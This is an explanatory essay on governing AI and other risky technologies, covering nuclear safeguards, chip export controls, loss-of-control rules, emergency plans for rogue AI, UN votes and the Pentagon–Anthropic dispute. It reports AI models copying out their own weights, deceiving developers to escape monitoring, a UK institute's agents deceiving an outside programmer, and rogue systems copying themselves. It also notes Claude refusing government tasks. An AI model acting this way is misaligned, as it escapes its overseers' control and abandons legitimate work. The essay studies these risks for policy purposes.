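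Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Parson, a professor of environmental law, thinks the dilemma is real but that governments often escape it. A new technology may do harm in a familiar way, as when a new engine emits gases whose effects chemists already understand. Nuclear power and civil aviation are harder to analyse, but competent organisations run them and almost everyone accepts strict controls, so precautions are built into the equipment and daily operations. When biologists in the 1970s feared that genetic engineering might create dangerous organisms, they paused the experiments until they had agreed on safety rules.

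Parson counts civilian nuclear power as a success, although Perrow wanted to abandon it. Experts expect the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 to cause about 4,000 early deaths from cancer. Pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010, more than three times as many. The comparison leaves out the towns that people had to abandon. Parson also concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of very rare disasters.

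AI has few of the advantages that helped in these cases. Its effects depend heavily on how people use it, and Parson lists it among technologies so loosely defined that one name covers many different activities. A law against "dangerous AI" could therefore easily restrict harmless programs and miss harmful ones.

Parson suggests two responses. Officials could take seriously harms that are plausible but unproven, by asking how people might want to use a new ability and stating openly how uncertain the answers are. They could also impose controls earlier, including limits on some research, and accept that some controls will turn out to be mistaken. The rules would then have to be easy to tighten or loosen, which means giving more power to expert agencies. Parson admits that this would make regulation less democratic and harder for companies to challenge. Another drawback is that industry will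 constantly press an agency to loosen rules if it can do so quickly.

### What inspectors would have to see

A government may know what it wants to forbid but be unable to check whether a rival is doing it. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that the chances of an arms control agreement depend on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use and how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces.

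Suppose a country might be hiding a banned project at one of 100 similar sites. If the project looks different from the air, a satellite can find it. If it looks the same as civilian work, inspectors who visit ten sites at random have a 10% chance of finding it, and they need to visit 90 for a 90% chance. The country may accept 90 visits if the sites are used for nothing else important, but it will probably refuse if they also hold trade secrets and military plans.

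| | Technology confined to a few places | Technology built into much of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Light monitoring is enough | Light monitoring is enough |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Close inspection is needed, and countries may tolerate it | Close inspection is needed, but it would expose too much |

Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to be rare in the bottom right of the table. Their argument concerns agreements between rivals, so it does not rule out domestic regulation of companies, which a government can inspect without asking another country.

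### How the world controls nuclear material

Nuclear technology belongs mostly in the bottom left of the table. The centrifuges that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Reactor fuel is typically 3–5% uranium-235, and weapons use about 90%. To reach 4% while keeping all 7 atoms, a plant has to remove 825 of the others, and to reach 90% it has to remove only about 167 more. A country with a stock of reactor fuel has therefore already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb.

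Fissile material is hard to make, and few places handle it. Large reactors and fuel plants are also hard to hide, so inspectors have somewhere to start.

The first attempt at international control of nuclear technology failed. In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bombs first. It also would not accept strict monitoring and sanctions, according to Trager (2022) in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*. Each side would have had to trust the other when it was most exposed.

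The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them in exchange for a promise to negotiate disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build such weapons, accepted inspections and received help with peaceful nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them by the 1970s. The treaty is only part of the reason, since the United States also promised to protect its allies. Trager mentions critics who think that sharing peaceful technology led some countries to build weapons they would not otherwise have built.

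The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections, known as safeguards. Its inspectors audit nuclear material by comparing a plant's records with their own measurements, and they use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved anything between visits. The agency assumes that a first bomb would need about 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

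At a large plant, inspectors need the cameras and seals as well as measurements. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure the total only to within 1%, they could miss 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Accounting also does not cover sites that a country has not declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities. The IAEA responded with an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access and allows them to collect dust samples to test for traces of nuclear material. Most countries have since accepted it.

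### Chips, copies and export controls

AI is much closer to the bottom right of the table. The same general-purpose model can help a hospital write letters and an army choose targets, and an outsider who sees only the data centre cannot tell which it is doing. An inspector could tell by reading every request, but this would also expose every user's confidential information.

AI chips are easier to control than AI models. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of these chips and as much electricity as a city, so governments can count chips and find data centres, roughly as the IAEA tracks uranium.

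The comparison no longer holds once a model exists, because a model can be copied without taking anything from its owner, whereas a theft of 25 kg of uranium leaves the owner with 25 kg less. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. Running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back.

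A government can impose export controls without its rival's consent, so they are attractive when an agreement is unlikely. Countries that supply nuclear technology began coordinating their export controls after India tested a bomb in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for research. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule set limits on computing speed and on how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia designed chips for China that exchanged data slowly enough to comply. The US government tightened the rule a year later. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a much better chip, the H200, if the government received 25% of the revenue.

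Export controls on chips can delay a rival, but they do not let the exporting country see how the rival uses the chips it has. They also give the rival a strong reason to make its own.

China has proposed controls on exports of its own AI. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), a draft list of 16 October covers 23 technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to serve foreign customers through a website, an app or a programming interface. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies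 in advance.

The distinction between deploying a model and offering access to it is sensible. A company that runs the model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it may be unable to do either once the model is on someone else's machines. The draft is less consistent about open models. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports, although an open release is the hardest kind to reverse.

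### What AI laws require on loss of control

Several governments now expect AI developers to prepare for loss of control, but they mean different things by it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. One of the four risks that developers must always assess is loss of control, which the code describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The other three are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, test the model against that level, and send its reasoning to the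 EU's AI Office. It must also report serious incidents, and has five days to report a serious security breach such as a model copying out its own weights.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish accurate information about those models, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and its listed causes include a model evading its developer's or user's control. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens lives. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer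 to escape monitoring also counts if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, is guidance without penalties. It makes preventing loss of control a basic principle, calls for people to keep control of important decisions, and warns that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for power. But it also uses "loss of control" to describe the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In that case people lose control of information, and the AI may be doing what its user asked.

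Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, criticise existing definitions of loss of control as too imprecise to act on. Chin and colleagues make a similar criticism about the word "control". SB 53 does not define loss of control, and the EU's definition depends on the word "reliably", which it does not define.

The UK AI Security Institute's incident in July 2026 shows why the definition of loss of control matters. The institute took three days to notice the problem, and people cannot correct a problem they don't know about. Yet it stopped its agents soon after noticing, so one could also say that people never lost the ability to shut them down. Under SB 53, the same events at a Californian company would not count as a reportable loss of control, because nobody was hurt. The rule about deceiving the developer probably would not apply either, because the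 model mainly deceived an outside programmer.

Stix and colleagues propose grading incidents by severity and duration. The mildest are deviations that people can correct. A bounded loss of control is much more harmful, but people could still end it, while a strict loss is permanent. A scale like this would let a law require reports of minor cases without treating each one as a disaster. Regulators need to hear about incidents in which nobody was hurt, just as airlines learn from near misses.

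### A waiting period for stronger models

None of these three sets of rules requires a developer to get government approval before training a more powerful model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a general pause but wants American law to go further than these rules do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators working inside the leading companies. The government could block training that it considered too dangerous. A company that built a much stronger model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

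If the waiting period simply added 90 days to each generation of models, it would make a one-year cycle about 25% longer but double a 90-day cycle. The rule would therefore slow development most when AI was speeding it up most, which is also when evaluators would be most likely to fall behind. But someone would have to decide what counts as a "much stronger" model, and a company could try to avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements.

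David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He means that companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones and would have the most influence on the details. But the objection is weaker against Amodei's proposed waiting period, which applies to companies with much stronger models and so would mostly hold back the leaders. A rule could also reduce the danger even if large companies gained from it. Congress could test Amodei's sincerity by exempting smaller developers and letting the government choose the evaluators.

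Foreign competition is a harder problem. An American waiting period would not bind Chinese companies, and an agreement to extend it to them would need inspectors who could see how each company used its own models. Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to refuse that kind of access.

### Planning for an emergency

Rules may fail, so governments also need plans for an AI system that people can no longer restrain. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, written for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) divide the response to such an incident into detecting it, alerting the people with authority to act, and containing the damage. They want governments and developers to agree on warning signs and responsibilities in advance, because there will be no time to negotiate them during an emergency.

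The incidents of 2026 suggest that the middle step needs the most urgent attention. The Australian government learned of the breach of its Medicare portal about three months late, and a similar delay in a serious attack would make any emergency plan useless. A fixed reporting deadline and a telephone line staffed at all hours would be cheap improvements.

An operator can contain an AI system that runs on a few known computers by cutting their power or network connection. Containment becomes very difficult if the system has copied itself widely. RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three extreme responses: detonating nuclear weapons at high altitude to damage electronics, shutting down the global internet, and releasing other software to hunt the rogue system. All three could do enormous harm to people and might still fail.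 Hospitals, water systems and emergency services depend on the electronics and networks that these measures could disable. Spending on detecting an incident in its first hour is therefore likely to achieve more than spending on a last resort.

### International rules on human control of weapons

Almost every government says that people should control nuclear weapons, yet the countries that own them have resisted putting this into an international text. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution, which is not legally binding, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed countries to publish policies stating that these systems will not independently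 start a decision to use nuclear weapons.

No nuclear-armed country voted for the resolution. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists nine opponents: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

In *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), Mennesson and Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, report some of the objections to a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear weapons systems. Russia thought the nuclear-armed countries should discuss the subject before the General Assembly did. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI in these systems, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan said that the resolution left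 out other nuclear risks from AI and did not allow for differences in how countries run their nuclear forces and what they disclose.

Countries that voted against the resolution may still oppose letting machines launch missiles. The resolution mentions the 2024 agreement between China and the United States, and a long-standing promise by Britain and France to keep people involved in every action critical to a decision on nuclear weapons. But it covers much more than that decision, because a command and communications system includes many computers that only carry or sort information. A country could sincerely reserve the launch decision for its president and still want AI to sort radar data.

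Better software could reduce false alarms, so the objection about benefits is fair, but it does not explain why a government could not accept human oversight of that software. Mennesson and Harjani say that countries still have to work out what human control and oversight should mean. Until they do, a government could satisfy the resolution by requiring approval from a person who has too little time or information to refuse.

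The American government also objects more broadly to international rules on AI. On the same day, it voted against a resolution on military AI in general, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the government's warning about "a global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under central control.

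A year later, members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons repeated the call for human control at the treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026) reports that the treaty has 75 parties and that all nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference. The agreement was therefore only among countries without nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had rejected the treaty when other countries adopted it in 2017, saying it was incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace for more than 70 years.

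Talks on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person's approval, include the countries that are building them. In November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

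Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so any one country can block a new measure. This gives the countries with the most advanced weapons a veto over limits on those weapons. The other countries could negotiate a stricter treaty elsewhere, but the countries that matter most might not join, as happened with the nuclear ban treaty.

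Trager thinks arms control generally does not happen when it would limit the power of strong countries. Countries could agree to ban biological and chemical weapons partly because some of the strongest considered them less useful than other weapons they had. Autonomous weapons look more useful and are harder to inspect. A drone that waits for a person's permission to attack may be physically identical to one that doesn't, and an army could change one into the other with new software.

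Trager suggests a treaty for autonomous weapons modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few countries could develop the most advanced weapons, and they would have an interest in stopping everyone else. Countries that did not develop them would be promised protection. This is more realistic than a complete ban, but it would be unfair in the same way as the nuclear treaty. Cheap drones are also much easier to make than plutonium, and Trager accepts that it may be impossible to stop the spread of simple, small-scale autonomous weapons. The plan would also do little to make the privileged countries keep their own weapons under human control.

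### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments also disagree with their suppliers about who should control military AI. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow every lawful use. Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes each side's fears in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

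Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also thought existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. The company's restrictions were only contract terms. It could not enforce them by technical means or see how the Pentagon used the model.

The Pentagon feared Anthropic's influence over military operations. A senior official, Emil Michael, wrote that the armed forces would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which Anthropic might disable or alter during a war. He also said that the company wanted a role in approving operations. According to his later account, its leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception to one of the two bans. A commander under attack could hardly wait for such permission.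 Anthropic said that it had never objected to a particular military operation.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. He threatened otherwise to label the company a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated the company as a danger and the second treated it as essential. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

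The two courts that reviewed the labels reached opposite results. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. It found no evidence that the company could reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The court said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but not to impose such broad penalties.

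On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label imposed under the other law by two votes to one, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. This law also covers the risk that a supplier might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that the government did not have to prove malice. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The judges also pointed to occasions when Claude had refused government tasks. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

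At a hearing in May, one judge in the majority called Claude unpredictable and the other called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and later dissented.

Nobody can fully predict what Claude will do. Anthropic took this as a reason to keep Claude from killing people unsupervised, and the Pentagon took it as a reason not to depend on the company that trains Claude. The Pentagon could reduce its dependence by testing each version itself and keeping a fixed copy, as it apparently already does. Changing suppliers would remove the two contractual bans but not the unpredictability, because every developer trains its own models and none can fully explain them. If training a model is enough to make a supplier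 a risk, any AI company could be considered a risk.

The Pentagon's objection to a company's veto is stronger than its claim about sabotage. Voters did not choose Anthropic, and the military cannot base its plans on rules that a supplier might change. But if the government may demand every lawful use, the only limits are legal ones, and Anthropic argued that the law on surveillance is out of date. Congress could settle much of this dispute by writing the limits into law, which would bind every supplier and administration equally.

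On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Full courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this court to grant it because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December. The label remained in force, and military contractors who used Claude in government work risked having to report that use and stop.
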